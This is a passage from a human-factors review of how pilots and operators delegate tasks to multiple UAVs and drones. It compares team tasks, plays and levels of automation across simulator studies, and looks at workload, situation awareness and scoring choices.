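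### How much time the pilots saved

Each pilot flew two missions with the planner and two planning by hand. Delegating a task took an average of 0.9 seconds less with the planner ($p = 0.006$), a small difference. Heilemann and colleagues excluded delegations that took more than 20 seconds, most of which were manual, so this figure understates the planner's advantage. But the 417 delegations came from only eight pilots, so the result is less certain than the $p$-value implies.

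The planner helped more when other tasks depended on the new one ($p < 0.001$). Most of the very long manual times also came from such tasks. This fits the example of the delayed attack, where the extra work is repairing the plan around the new task.

Both results concern planning software. The evidence on task size is that pilots saved 9.5 seconds by handing over a team task instead of separate vehicle tasks ($p < 0.001$). The size of the saving is uncertain because the method was not assigned at random. Pilots used team tasks in 81% of the situations that called for teamwork and vehicle tasks in the other 19%, and they may have kept vehicle tasks for the awkward cases, which would have taken longer with either method.

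Corrections also reduce the time saved. The planner turned the pilots' team tasks into 105 vehicle tasks, and pilots later moved nine of those to a different aircraft. If a typical team task produced four vehicle tasks, there were about 26 team tasks, or about one correction for every three team tasks. If each correction took eight seconds, the average saving would fall from 9.5 seconds to about 6.7.

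A jet flying at 230 metres per second covers about 2.2 kilometres in 9.5 seconds, which can matter when a missile site appears ahead. Heilemann and colleagues concluded that delegation may take too long in time-critical situations, and that the software may then have to help make the plan without being asked.

### Errors, workload and the pilots' opinions

Heilemann and colleagues conclude that delegating to teams reduces the potential for error, but they base this on the pilots' opinions in a questionnaire. They counted errors to compare manual planning with the planner, and found only five, three with manual planning and two with the planner. That is too few to show which method causes fewer mistakes.

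The time taken to find and correct those errors differed much more, averaging about 180 seconds by hand and 20 seconds with the planner. These averages are unreliable because they cover only three cases and two cases, but the gap has a clear explanation. The planner flagged the conflict, while a pilot planning by hand had to find it.

The evidence on workload is also mostly opinion. In a second experiment, the same pilots each flew six complete missions, from take-off to the return flight, against increasingly strong air defences. They completed every mission, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. Heilemann and colleagues didn't compare workload between team tasks and vehicle tasks, so the study doesn't show that team tasks made the job easier.

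The pilots also rated the system as intuitive, and trusted the UAVs so much that they kept monitoring to a minimum. The favourable ratings deserve some caution because Heilemann had a patent pending on a method for controlling several vehicles. The minimal monitoring is a bigger concern because the experiment included no deliberate failures of the planner or the UAVs, so complacency could have been widespread without affecting any result. Heilemann and colleagues recommend including such failures in future studies.

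### When pilots wanted a particular aircraft

For single-vehicle tasks, most pilots strongly preferred to choose both the UAV and the task's place in that UAV's task list, rather than let the planner choose the aircraft. Some pilots, though, mostly chose a UAV and let the planner find the place, and one either chose the exact place or left everything to the planner.

Heilemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the pilots had spare capacity, since an overloaded pilot would probably have handed over more. But a busy pilot may also stick to a familiar method because looking for a better one takes effort. The pattern may also reflect the work itself, since a pilot can quickly place one task by hand but not several that depend on each other.

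Pilots reassigned nine vehicle tasks, all of which the planner had given to the pilot's own jet. The three pilots who made these changes did not want to carry out the tasks themselves. The plan was feasible by the planner's criteria, which did not include what the pilot wanted to do personally. One standing instruction, such as "give me no attack tasks" (a negative constraint in Miller's terms), might have prevented all nine corrections.

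The same problem appeared in later work from the Munich group. *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a doctoral thesis on directing UAVs from a fighter, reports four simulator studies with a total of 18 Air Force pilots. In the first, ten pilots used three UAVs to destroy two missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Afterwards, Dudek replayed the mission with each pilot and asked about the commands the pilot had used.

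The replays produced 178 cases of appropriate use and 39 of faulty use. In nine of the faulty cases, the scheduling software chose a different aircraft from the one the pilot had in mind, and five of those nine times, it chose the pilot's own jet. The software optimized mainly for a short plan and didn't account for each aircraft's heading, so it could pass over a UAV already flying towards the target. Dudek combined repeated uses of the same function into one case, so these counts aren't error rates.

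Pilots also wanted to direct individual aircraft for reasons other than mistakes. In 56 of the 178 appropriate cases, they were positioning their forces, for example by pulling a UAV away from a threat or moving it closer to where they expected to need it next. A task such as "attack the launcher" doesn't cover this preparation, because the pilot is acting on a guess about what will happen later. The finding fits the 2010 experiment, in which operators did best with a high delegation level and the option of manual control.

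The largest group of faulty cases, 16 of the 39, occurred because the software's default reconnaissance altitude was above the clouds, so the UAVs could not take usable pictures. In some cases this noticeably delayed the reconnaissance. A larger task contains more details that the software fills in, and the pilot has less reason to look at each one.

Dudek's results can't show whether team tasks are better, because all four studies used vehicle tasks. In the third, eight pilots had to stop vehicles from crossing a river, and could name a UAV for each attack or let the software choose one. Naming a UAV generally took longer but let the pilot use weapons evenly across the aircraft. The software chose any UAV with a suitable weapon, which risked using up one aircraft's supply too soon. Dudek doesn't report performance separately for the two options, so the value of picking the aircraft is unknown.

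In the fourth study, pilots delegated more than the designer had intended. The same eight pilots set the direction and fuse for attacks on groups of vehicles, with software that either proposed settings in advance or criticised the pilot's own settings afterwards. Pilots took 6.3 seconds per attack when the software proposed settings and 10.6 seconds when it criticised theirs. Dudek counted eight cases in which pilots using the critical version submitted settings they knew were wrong so that the software would calculate a solution for them.

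### Handing over the whole mission goal

The Munich group had tried a higher level of delegation before it built the central planner. Schulte and Meitinger (2010) put software agents on up to five UAVs and gave them the mission goal as a team task. The agents negotiated how to divide the work. Gangl, Lettl and Schulte (2013) tested this system with people in the cockpit of a fighter simulator. Heilemann and colleagues summarise the outcome as weaker situation awareness, less control and signs of complacency.

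A related design by Meitinger and Schulte (2009) went further by making four UAV agents partners that pursued the mission on their own initiative alongside the pilot. The pilot could find the agents' combined behaviour hard to understand.

These studies give reason for caution about delegating whole missions, but they differ from the 2021 experiment in more than the size of the task. The earlier UAVs divided the work among themselves, while the 2021 planner put every assignment on a timeline where the pilot could see and change it. The loss of awareness may therefore have come from negotiation the pilots could not see, rather than from the size of the task. An experiment could separate these two possible causes by giving pilots the same mission goal and the same visible timeline with both kinds of coordination.

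However, the visible timeline may not be enough. In Roth and Schulte (2022), *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, ten military helicopter pilots received requests from ground units to borrow one of their three UAVs. Depending on the condition, they fitted each request into the mission by hand, chose among several solutions, or received one recommended solution. The task was the same size in all three conditions, so the comparison is more about authority than delegation level.

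With a recommendation, pilots responded in about 17 seconds, compared with 25 when they planned by hand, and rated their workload slightly lower. But when the experimenters froze the simulation and asked where the UAVs were, the pilots' errors were about a quarter larger than after planning by hand. They also drew larger areas of uncertainty around the positions, so they seem to have been aware that they knew the positions less well. Roth and Schulte describe the results as trends that were not statistically significant. They explain the larger errors by saying that people remember a plan better after working it out themselves, which would also apply to team tasks. Heilemann and colleagues didn't test their pilots' awareness this way.

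Dudek decided against letting pilots state goals. Doing so would reduce the pilot's work, but the agents' greater freedom could make the UAVs' behaviour harder to follow, and earlier studies had already shown that task-based control worked. None of the four studies tested this design decision. Dudek's suggestions for future research include tasks for whole teams, which pilots could form and dissolve as needed, and a method in which the pilot specifies only the effect that the team should achieve.

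Schulte's group has also returned to team tasks in *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025), which proposes a menu of "Quick Tactics" for helicopter pilots who direct many drones. The pilot picks a coordinated attack or a reconnaissance, selects the targets or the area, and may hold some drones back for other uses. Software chooses the team, divides the work and proposes a plan, which the pilot approves, adjusts or rejects.

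For an attack, the software looks for the assignment of drones to targets that gives the highest probability of success, and it may need several drones for one target. Suppose one hit destroys the target, each drone has a 70% chance of hitting it, and the required probability of success is 90%. One drone isn't enough, but two would reach

$$1 - (1 - 0.7)^2 = 91\%.$$

The pilot doesn't have to do this calculation, but must still confirm that each target is a threat and, after the attack, that it has been destroyed. The delegation level is therefore high, but the pilot keeps authority over the most serious decision.

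For reconnaissance, Mendes Pedro and Schulte suggest that the drones coordinate among themselves, because the best flight paths are too complex for a central planner to calculate quickly. They acknowledge that this may make it harder to give the pilot useful feedback, a weakness of the group's earlier designs. The paper describes a concept that German Army pilots were to test later.

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display from the German Aerospace Center that addresses the feedback problem. Planning software proposes complete plans for a fighter and its UAVs, and the pilot compares them side by side. Each plan has an expected success rate, with separate figures for meeting the objectives and for risk. Coloured icons mark the causes of problems, and the pilot can open them for details. If a missile site appears near a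 target, for example, one plan might offer a better chance of success and another a better chance that the UAVs survive. Ernst and colleagues developed the display with fighter pilots but had not yet evaluated it with them. An evaluation should test whether pilots who choose between such summaries also know what each UAV is about to do.

### FLEX-IT and the full range of control

The US Air Force instead offered every level in one interface. Its FLEX-IT project (Flexible Levels of Execution – Interface Technologies) let an operator switch between flying a UAV by hand with stick and throttle, several intermediate modes, and plays called by voice. The general aim of such designs, as described in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Miller, Draper and colleagues, 2013), is to let a person instruct, redirect and overrule automation as flexibly as they would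 well-trained human subordinates.

Pilots in Munich could usually delegate nothing smaller than a task. FLEX-IT also allowed lower-level control, and one of its intermediate modes, called "noodle," falls between manual flying and giving orders. A flexible line extends from the nose of the UAV symbol on the map, and the operator bends it with the stick and throttle to draw the path the aircraft will fly next. An operator could use this mode to steer a UAV around a hill without flying it manually or placing a series of waypoints.

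Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise three evaluations:

- Nineteen UAV operators saw storyboards and a demonstration. Their ratings and comments were favourable, particularly about moving between levels.
- Pilots and video gamers used a version for several UAVs in 90-minute sessions while thinking aloud. They found it promising but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use.
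- A small experiment timed the noodle mode. Operators could typically draw a complex path in less than a minute, which the researchers estimated would save 90% of the attention needed to fly it.

The 90% figure is an estimate based on how long the flight would have taken. An operator who spends one minute drawing a ten-minute flight path has the other nine minutes free only if the aircraft doesn't need watching. The three evaluations support the usability of FLEX-IT, but none compared mission success at different delegation levels, so they don't support choosing any particular level.

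Other experiments in the same Air Force programme suggest that offering many levels of automation has drawbacks. In one, operators either set the level of automation for analysing images themselves or had the system adjust it according to their performance. Those who set it themselves were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere but took slightly longer over the images. In another, operators first allocated tasks to UAVs and then planned the routes. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. Ruff and Calhoun suspect that people lose track of what the automation is doing when levels are mixed. These experiments mainly varied how much authority the software had, but the same confusion could arise in FLEX-IT if one UAV is running a play while the operator steers another by hand.

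### Flying as well as supervising

A pilot who supervises UAVs from a fighter has to keep that fighter safe. The fighter is also part of the team, so the planner may assign it tasks. Its position affects which UAVs can help it and which threats can reach it. An operator on the ground can send every aircraft towards a missile site without personal danger, but the same plan may be unacceptable for a pilot even if it is efficient.

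The Munich experiments reproduced this part of the problem better than the physical work of flying. Heilemann and colleagues automated much of the radar work and gave the jet a capable autopilot, which the pilots used more than 70% of the time in the complete missions. Since flying took so little effort, they expected that directing UAVs from the jet would, in most situations, be about as complex as directing them from a ground station. In Dudek's third and fourth studies, the jet flew a holding pattern by itself.

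Dudek's third study indicates how cockpit work could interfere with delegation. Pilots gave orders by voice, by touch gestures, or by looking at an object and pressing a button. In some missions they also had to answer radio calls or watch for a red triangle on the map. They answered fewer radio calls when they delegated by voice, and caught fewer triangles when they delegated by touch or gaze. This agrees with multiple resource theory and means the best way to give an order depends on what else the pilot is doing. Team tasks may also have an advantage in the cockpit, since giving one order occupies the pilot's voice or hands for less time than giving three.

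Approving a plan also takes attention. In Dudek's second study, six pilots rated the system after a mission and considered it very important to be able to give some orders that took effect immediately, without a review of the plan. Four asked for an "abort" command that would get a UAV out of danger at once. One described a UAV that flew into range of an anti-aircraft site to attack an enemy aircraft, when its survival should have taken priority. A pilot in a hurry would need that command to be simple, quick to give and addressed to one aircraft, even if a team task had sent the UAV there.

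The simulator didn't move, and it left out most of the radio traffic of a real mission. Vibration and hard turns could make a touchscreen difficult to use, and a busy radio could interfere with voice commands. To measure the effect of flying, experimenters would have to give the same pilots the same team and vehicle tasks twice, once with the autopilot on and once while they fly the jet through an attack.

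## Group commands in larger and mixed fleets

The earlier experiments gave little sign that delegating large tasks helps more as vehicles are added, although it should, because nobody can keep giving individual orders to fifteen aircraft for long. Flexible interfaces helped people with four RoboFlag robots but not with eight, and in MUSIM the advantage of plays did not grow significantly between three UAVs and five.

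One possible reason is that a group command replaces only part of the operator's work. Suppose each vehicle needs $c$ minutes of instructions per hour, plus $h$ minutes for problems of its own, such as a failing battery. An operator who instructs $n$ vehicles one by one is busy for $n(c+h)$ minutes. If the vehicles form $g$ groups and each group needs only one set of instructions, the total is

$$gc + nh.$$

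With $c = h = 3$ and two groups, five vehicles take 30 minutes of the operator's time each hour if commanded individually and 21 if commanded in groups. Fifteen vehicles would take 90 minutes individually, which is more than the hour available, and 51 in groups. Group commands therefore save 9 minutes with five vehicles and 39 with fifteen. But the operator spends 45 of those 51 minutes on individual problems, and with more than 18 vehicles the work exceeds an hour even with group commands.

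### Students who switched to teams

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020), five aerospace students in Melbourne searched for wildfires for 30 minutes. They started with three UAVs and received more in each of the next two ten-minute phases, ending with more than six. They could command each UAV separately or put it in a team responsible for one area. Software helped assign aircraft within a team and plan their paths.

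Average workload ratings rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 5.9 in the second and 7.8 in the third, while the students' ratings of their own situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.0. A measure of brain activity that tends to rise with workload also increased in each phase. Eye movements became less orderly and mouse clicks more frequent when the fleet first grew, but neither changed significantly between the second phase and the third. Planke and colleagues suggest that clicking had reached its limit. Team commands could also explain why clicking levelled off, since adding an aircraft to a team takes few clicks.

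The search area grew along with the fleet, and the phases always came in the same order. The students rated all three after the mission had ended, when they knew how it had developed.

The students tended to command UAVs individually in the first phase and to use teams later. Planke and colleagues observed better awareness under team management, but every student had the option of using team commands, so the study had no condition without them for comparison. Students who kept to individual commands said they didn't trust the software, which they found opaque or unreliable. Any difference between them and the other students could be due to that distrust, or to skill, as easily as to the type of command.

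The measure of unfinished maintenance work can't settle the matter either. It gave each UAV up to six penalty points for problems such as low fuel or a weak radio link. One of the six was for not belonging to a team, so an operator who managed every aircraft perfectly by hand would still have received a point for each.

Planke and colleagues attribute the growing difficulty mainly to interactions between aircraft. With $n$ aircraft there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might get in each other's way or search the same ground, so three UAVs make 3 pairs and seven make 21. If the seven form three teams and software coordinates the aircraft within each team, the operator must consider only three pairs of teams. Fuel and radio problems grow more slowly, in proportion to fleet size, but teams don't remove them. Students using teams still had to command individual aircraft to fix a fault, send one elsewhere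 or aim a sensor at a fire. Sometimes they failed to step in because they were busy, had overlooked the aircraft or assumed that the software would handle the problem.

Jiang, Jose and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models*, compared three levels of control. Fifteen students searched a simulated city after an earthquake, with four UAVs available. At the lowest level, they could only fly one UAV by direct control. At the middle level, they could also select one or several UAVs and send them to a destination, and at the highest, they could set a series of waypoints. Frustration was significantly lower at the middle and highest levels than at the lowest, and mental demand was probably lower too ($p = 0.058$ for the overall difference). The middle level both added group selection and removed the need to fly by hand, so the benefit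 may not have come from group selection at all. The study measured awareness and the students' ratings, but not how many people they rescued.

### Twelve vehicles in the air, on land and at sea

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a prototype station from which one operator defends a military base with aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. To watch a building from the air, the operator picks an air surveillance play and the building. Software then recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and other factors, finds a route that avoids no-fly zones, and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle*, 2022).

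This play needs only one aircraft, so it isn't a group command. It resembles a vehicle task for any aircraft in the Munich experiment, but choosing the vehicle is probably harder in a mixed fleet, where a boat may be closest to the building but unsuitable for viewing its roof. IMPACT also has plays for several vehicles at once, and the operator can add constraints or steer a vehicle manually.

The first trial of IMPACT had no comparison condition. Seven people from an Air Force base took part, and six finished. They had 13 plays and six vehicles, and flew one 20-minute mission that was partly meant to find faults in the design.

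A larger evaluation compared IMPACT with a station that represented the standard of the time and had no plays. Eight people with military experience each supervised twelve vehicles, four of each kind, in four one-hour missions. Each person used each station for one simpler and one more complex mission. With IMPACT, they scored better on several measures of mission performance, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks, and rated the station more usable. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, conclude that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

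The result is encouraging for plays in a large fleet, particularly because every participant used both stations. But the stations differed in more than delegation level. IMPACT also had new symbols, menus that opened on the map and showed only relevant plays, and displays that explained the software's plans. The researchers interpreted the result as support for their way of designing displays. To isolate the effect of the plays, they would have needed a comparison station that had the same map and symbols and lacked only the plays.

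The fleet also stayed at twelve, so the evaluation can't show whether plays become more valuable as vehicles are added. A comparison at both four and twelve vehicles would test this.

In IMPACT, a member of the research team played a sensor operator, who watched the camera pictures and reported what they showed. This left the main operators free to concentrate on where the vehicles went, unlike those in MUSIM. They called 388 plays in 16 hours of missions, or about one every two and a half minutes. Because the work was shared, IMPACT's twelve vehicles per operator aren't comparable with MUSIM's three or five.

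Plays also created some work, since an operator running several has to remember which event each one responds to. Frost and colleagues added a task list to IMPACT for operators who share a mission with a partner. Twenty-four people used it, half with a human partner and half with a software one. They rated the list well, but wanted to see more easily which play belonged to which task and how far each task had progressed. The redesign gives a task and its plays the same colour, but doesn't change the size of the command.

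### When one aircraft needs attention

NASA's 2024 wildfire simulation gives an idea of how easily an operator can miss an individual problem. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten licensed drone pilots supervise four small UAVs mapping a fire. The pilots always had the same three plays: return to base, land immediately, and take over another aircraft's route. They could apply each play to one, several or all of the aircraft.

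In half the missions, a software assistant also displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, explained changes in the score, and recommended a play when it reached 50. The assistant changed the advice and alerts but not the delegation level.

Ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly with and without the assistant. Average NASA-TLX scores were 20.9 and 22.4, both low. Dulchinos and colleagues also report no significant difference in performance, but the number of pilots who did anything about the problem differed greatly:

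| Event | Pilots who acted, without the assistant | Pilots who acted, with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One UAV's battery drains too fast | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bad weather affects all four UAVs | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Eight pilots responded to the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none responded only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur with a probability of

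$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

For the weather, the corresponding figure is about 6%. The assistant therefore almost certainly helped with the battery, although ten pilots and one scripted fault are not much to generalise from. A pilot who hasn't noticed a failing battery has little reason to report a higher workload, so the equal workload ratings are also less reassuring than they seem.

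The weather event was easier to resolve than the battery problem, although the experimenters called it the complex one. A single command sent all four aircraft home, and one would also have been enough for forty. The battery problem took two commands, one to bring the aircraft back and another to give its route to a different UAV. Pilots were also more likely to notice the weather unaided, so the group command was most useful for the problem they found more easily. It did not help them notice the battery problem.

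### From five drones to fifteen

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) varied fleet size. Six experienced drone pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city, in which simulated drones automatically inspected five buildings. A pilot could send a drone to another surface by placing waypoints, or fly it by hand when, for example, it lost its GPS signal. Each pilot flew seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order.

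| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet, out of 532 | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (maximum 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is around ten drones. The awareness scores support a similar limit, or a lower one, since most of the decline came between five and ten drones. Part of that decline may reflect harder questions, though, because pilots had to say how many drones had stopped and why, and larger fleets had more GPS failures.

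The fall in output per drone is weaker evidence because the drones were running out of points to cover. Fifteen drones working at the five-drone rate would have covered 594 points, but the buildings had only 532, so no pilot could have averaged more than 35.5 per drone. Pilots actually averaged 32.1, about 90% of that maximum. The fleet still covered a quarter more points with 15 drones than with 10.

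The pilots intervened by hand more with five drones than with fifteen. With five, one pilot described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With fifteen, most left the drones to the software and dealt with alerts. One said that with too many drones "my priority is to keep everyone safe". Another placed waypoints before take-off to prevent trouble later. The Melbourne students had also delegated more as their fleet grew, but by commanding teams. FleetScape had no group commands, so its pilots could delegate more only by intervening less.

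Two of the pilots asked for groups, such as one for all the drones at the same building. Xu and colleagues think this would help, and compare it with strategy games in which players control many units at once. But they note that grouping drones is harder because the pilot must still consider each one's condition. For example, a drone that has lost its GPS signal can't follow a group order to move to the next building. Repeating the 5, 10 and 15-drone missions with and without groups could show how much grouping helps. If its main benefit is that pilots give fewer instructions, it should help more as fleet size increases. But if most of the work with 15 drones is handling GPS failures and low batteries, grouping may make little difference.

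In a much larger fleet, group commands are the only realistic option. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes field exercises that DARPA ran at US Army urban training sites, where one commander directed a swarm of real robots of different types. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload even with tactics designed for whole groups, so ordering each robot individually would presumably have been unworkable. The exercises therefore don't show which method is better for fleets of five or ten, where both are possible.

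Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, argue that researchers have focused too much on how many vehicles a person can manage and too little on how people and software should work together. FleetScape's limit of ten drones, for example, applies to one interface, one type of mission and one rate of GPS failures. Halving the failures might raise that limit more than adding group commands would.

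### Saying a command instead of clicking it

Operators in the IMPACT evaluation could call the same plays by mouse, touch or voice. The delegation level was the same with each method, because "air surveillance" hands over as much work when spoken as when clicked. Operators called only three of the 388 plays by voice and none by touch. The speech system got about 23% of words wrong even when operators used phrases it was built to recognise, and some operators found the permitted phrasing too restrictive. However, they asked most of their questions by voice, such as which vehicle could reach a place fastest, probably because clicking through to the answer took longer.

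A language model, which can interpret ordinary sentences, could remove the need for fixed phrases. An operator might say "keep the north side of the base under watch until dark" and leave the software to choose the vehicles and plays. This changes two things at once, since the operator speaks freely and also delegates a larger task. A study that compared it only with clicking on individual vehicles could not separate them. Four conditions would:

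| | Selected from menus | Spoken or typed in the operator's own words |
|---|---|---|
| **One vehicle's task** | Choose a UAV, a route and a camera setting | "Send the second UAV along the north fence" |
| **A goal for the group** | Choose "watch an area", the north side and an end time | "Keep the north side under watch until dark" |

The difference between rows measures the effect of delegation level, and the difference between columns measures the effect of input method. The group goal should also be tested at more than one fleet size, since its main advantage is supposed to appear with many vehicles.

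Free wording also adds a source of error that menus don't have. When IMPACT failed to recognise a phrase, the operator could usually see that nothing had happened and try again. A language model might instead turn a vague sentence into a sensible-looking plan for the wrong stretch of fence. The experimenters would therefore need to count the plans operators approved by mistake.

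## Why the experiments disagree

Plays had a clear advantage in the 2009 Army experiment. In the NASA experiment published in 2018, which used the same simulator, the advantage was smaller and workload ratings didn't differ. Results from other laboratories differed from both. The main cases are below, with dashes for missing figures.

| Study | What it compared | Vehicles | Participants | Main result | Surprise event | Workload rating |
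|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlag, 2005 | Plays, waypoints or both | Up to 8 robots | – | Flexible interfaces better with four robots, not with eight | Plays helped against an unpredictable opponent | Slightly higher with both |
| MAUVE, 2005 | Four levels of help with a schedule | 4 | 12 | In the busy mission, veto level best and advice worst | Cancelled targets: no reliable difference in wrong strikes | No clear difference |
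| MUSIM, 2009 | Single commands, scripts, plays | Several | – | Plays fastest | Not tested | Lowest with plays |
| Shaw and colleagues, 2010 | Three delegation levels | 3 | – | Highest level best | Fastest with highest level | – |
| OPS-USERS, 2010 | Three intervals between new plans | 4 | 31 | Operators who cooperated with the planner did best | Not tested | High for operators who ignored the prompts |
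| IMPACT, 2017 | Station with plays, older station without | 12 | 8 | Better on several measures with plays | – | – |
| MUSIM, 2018 | Manual control, sensor aids, plays | 3 or 5 per pair | 12 in 6 pairs | Plays faster in the city, but no significant lead in overall score over manual control | Not tested | No difference |
| Munich, 2021 | Vehicle tasks, team tasks | 3 | 8 | Team tasks 9.5 seconds quicker to delegate | No deliberate failures | Not compared |

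Some of these results don't really conflict, because the experiments varied different things. MAUVE mainly varied authority and the display, and OPS-USERS varied how often the planner interrupted, so neither can contradict a finding about the size of a command. All the comparisons of task size are from before 2025, and FleetScape, from 2026, varied the number of drones instead.

### Conditions that varied within an experiment

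Tempo is one of the best-supported explanations, because experimenters changed it while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. In MAUVE, the levels of help produced different scores only in the mission with 13 changes, so a difference between interfaces can go undetected in a quiet mission. In OPS-USERS, Cummings and colleagues varied the replanning rate and found that very frequent replanning could hurt performance. A quiet mission doesn't explain the weak result for plays in MUSIM in 2018, though, because something happened about every 11 seconds.

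The type of event matters too. Fern and colleagues had the same pairs work in a city and on a suburban road, and the effect of plays on attack time depended significantly on the area ($p < 0.01$). The area also had large effects of its own:

| Measure | City | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Time to mark a civilian vehicle | 9 s | 74 s |
| Time to find and track a Humvee | 11 s | 38 s |
| High-value targets attacked | 40% | 59% |

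In the city, every vehicle came out of the same entrance, so operators spotted it quickly but could soon lose it among buildings and traffic. On the road, they had to search a larger area, but the vehicles stayed in view for longer. Plays made attacks much faster in the city but had no clear effect on the road, so experiments that tested only one of these settings would have reached different conclusions. The 2009 experiment may have found a larger advantage partly because of where its targets appeared.

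Authority is harder to separate from task size. Roth and Schulte varied only authority and found trends towards quicker responses and weaker awareness. This suggests that greater authority can produce some of the effects people expect from larger tasks.

This could help explain why delegation looks better in MUSIM, where the operator kept the decision to fire, than in the earlier Munich studies, where UAV agents divided the work among themselves. No experiment in the table tested small and large tasks both with and without required approval.

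Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that the operator checks anything. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a system for up to eight combat UAVs in which the operator could accept or reject each plan the system proposed. The plans were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them. Operators killed more non-targets under higher levels of automation. Two control stations with the same nominal authority level can therefore differ greatly in how much the operator actually decides.

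Keeping lower levels available helped in RoboFlag's second experiment, which tested this directly. In the third, Parasuraman and colleagues separately varied two features that most later studies combined: how abstract a command could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several. The advantage of flexible interfaces disappeared with eight robots, perhaps because operators no longer had time to use the extra options. Shaw's surprise event made manual control essential, but the Munich pilots managed without it in an experiment with no deliberate failures.

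Differences in reliability may also explain some of the disagreement, though most of the delegation experiments left reliability out. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that when Ruff's group made an automated aid less reliable, performance fell, partly because operators trusted it less, and that this loss of trust grew with the number of vehicles. In other experiments they review, reliable automation reduced workload, but even perfect reliability didn't stop performance from falling when workload increased. If a play works every time in one simulator and fails one time in ten in another, the two laboratories could easily reach different conclusions about plays in general.

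### Differences between laboratories

Other explanations depend on comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once. The most popular is that plays work well when they match the scored tasks. This can't fully explain why the two MUSIM experiments disagree, because the plays suited the mission in both.

The experiments differed in how closely the plays matched the measurements. In 2009, the experimenters timed attacks, which "Prosecute Target" shortens directly. In the 2018 composite score, attacks made up less than a third of the available points in a typical mission, and speed didn't count. This match doesn't explain every result, since operators with the highest delegation level in Shaw's experiment also responded fastest to an event that no play covered.

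The baseline can change which advantage appears. The 2018 experiment had two possible baselines for plays, and they lead to different conclusions:

| Plays compared with | Share of high-value targets attacked | Time to attack in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | About the same (60% against 56%) | About half as long (33 s against 65 s) |
| Sensor aids | Almost twice as high (60% against 32%) | The same (33 s against 32 s) |

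A laboratory whose standard control station already had the sensor aids would have reported that plays make operators more accurate but no faster. One whose station had only manual control would have reported the reverse. The IMPACT comparison isolated the effect of plays even less well, because the older station used as its baseline also lacked many other features. "Manual" control also usually includes an autopilot, which handled the basic flying in every UAV study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared.

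Training differed between laboratories and sometimes between conditions. Before the first measured mission in 2018, the gamers practiced the basic controls and the four tasks for an hour, then had two practice missions with each control mode. The first hour gave them extra practice with manual control, although operators who used plays still needed the basic controls for much of their work. Plays still did better. More practice might have widened their lead, or narrowed it by making the gamers better at aiming a second camera.

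Training could explain why experienced Israeli operators got better results with similar sensor aids, but their missions and their versions of the aids also differed. None of the experiments in the table randomly assigned people to short or long training, so they cannot establish how much of the disagreement is due to training.

The experiments also differ in whether the operator flies an aircraft while supervising the others, and none of them isolated the effect of this difference. The Munich pilots sat in a simulated jet but left most of the flying to an autopilot. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), twelve professional pilots always did a tracking task and a monitoring task by hand. In a third task, they had to identify a target, select a weapon and release it, with no, partial or full automation. To study the effect of flying,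 an experimenter could replace that third task with directing several UAVs and test whether higher-level commands improve the flying.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people detected and fired on targets while also handling a ground robot and answering messages. Participants performed worse when they had too many complex tasks at once, but a robot with some autonomy let them concentrate on the difficult work and step in only when necessary. If the same applies in a cockpit, a pilot should gain more from using high-level commands than an operator with no other duties would.

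Operators shared control in the 2018 experiment but worked alone in the 2009 one, which may also have reduced the advantage of plays in 2018. But the play for attacking targets also did less in 2018, and the missions and participants may have differed too. A direct test would have single operators and pairs fly the same missions with the same plays.

### How scoring can change the winner

Even with identical data, two laboratories can rank the same interfaces differently. Suppose operators face 20 targets. With single commands, they attack 18 correctly and take 60 seconds each time. With a play, they attack 16 correctly and take 35 seconds. If a correct attack earns 10 points and each second costs $p$ points, the score for $c$ correct attacks in a total of $t$ seconds is

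$$S = 10c - pt.$$

The 20 attacks take 1,200 seconds with single commands and 700 with the play.

| Scoring rule | Single commands | Play |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for time | 180 | 160 |
| 0.1 points lost per second | 60 | 90 |
| 0.1 points lost per second, and 20 per wrong attack | 20 | 10 |

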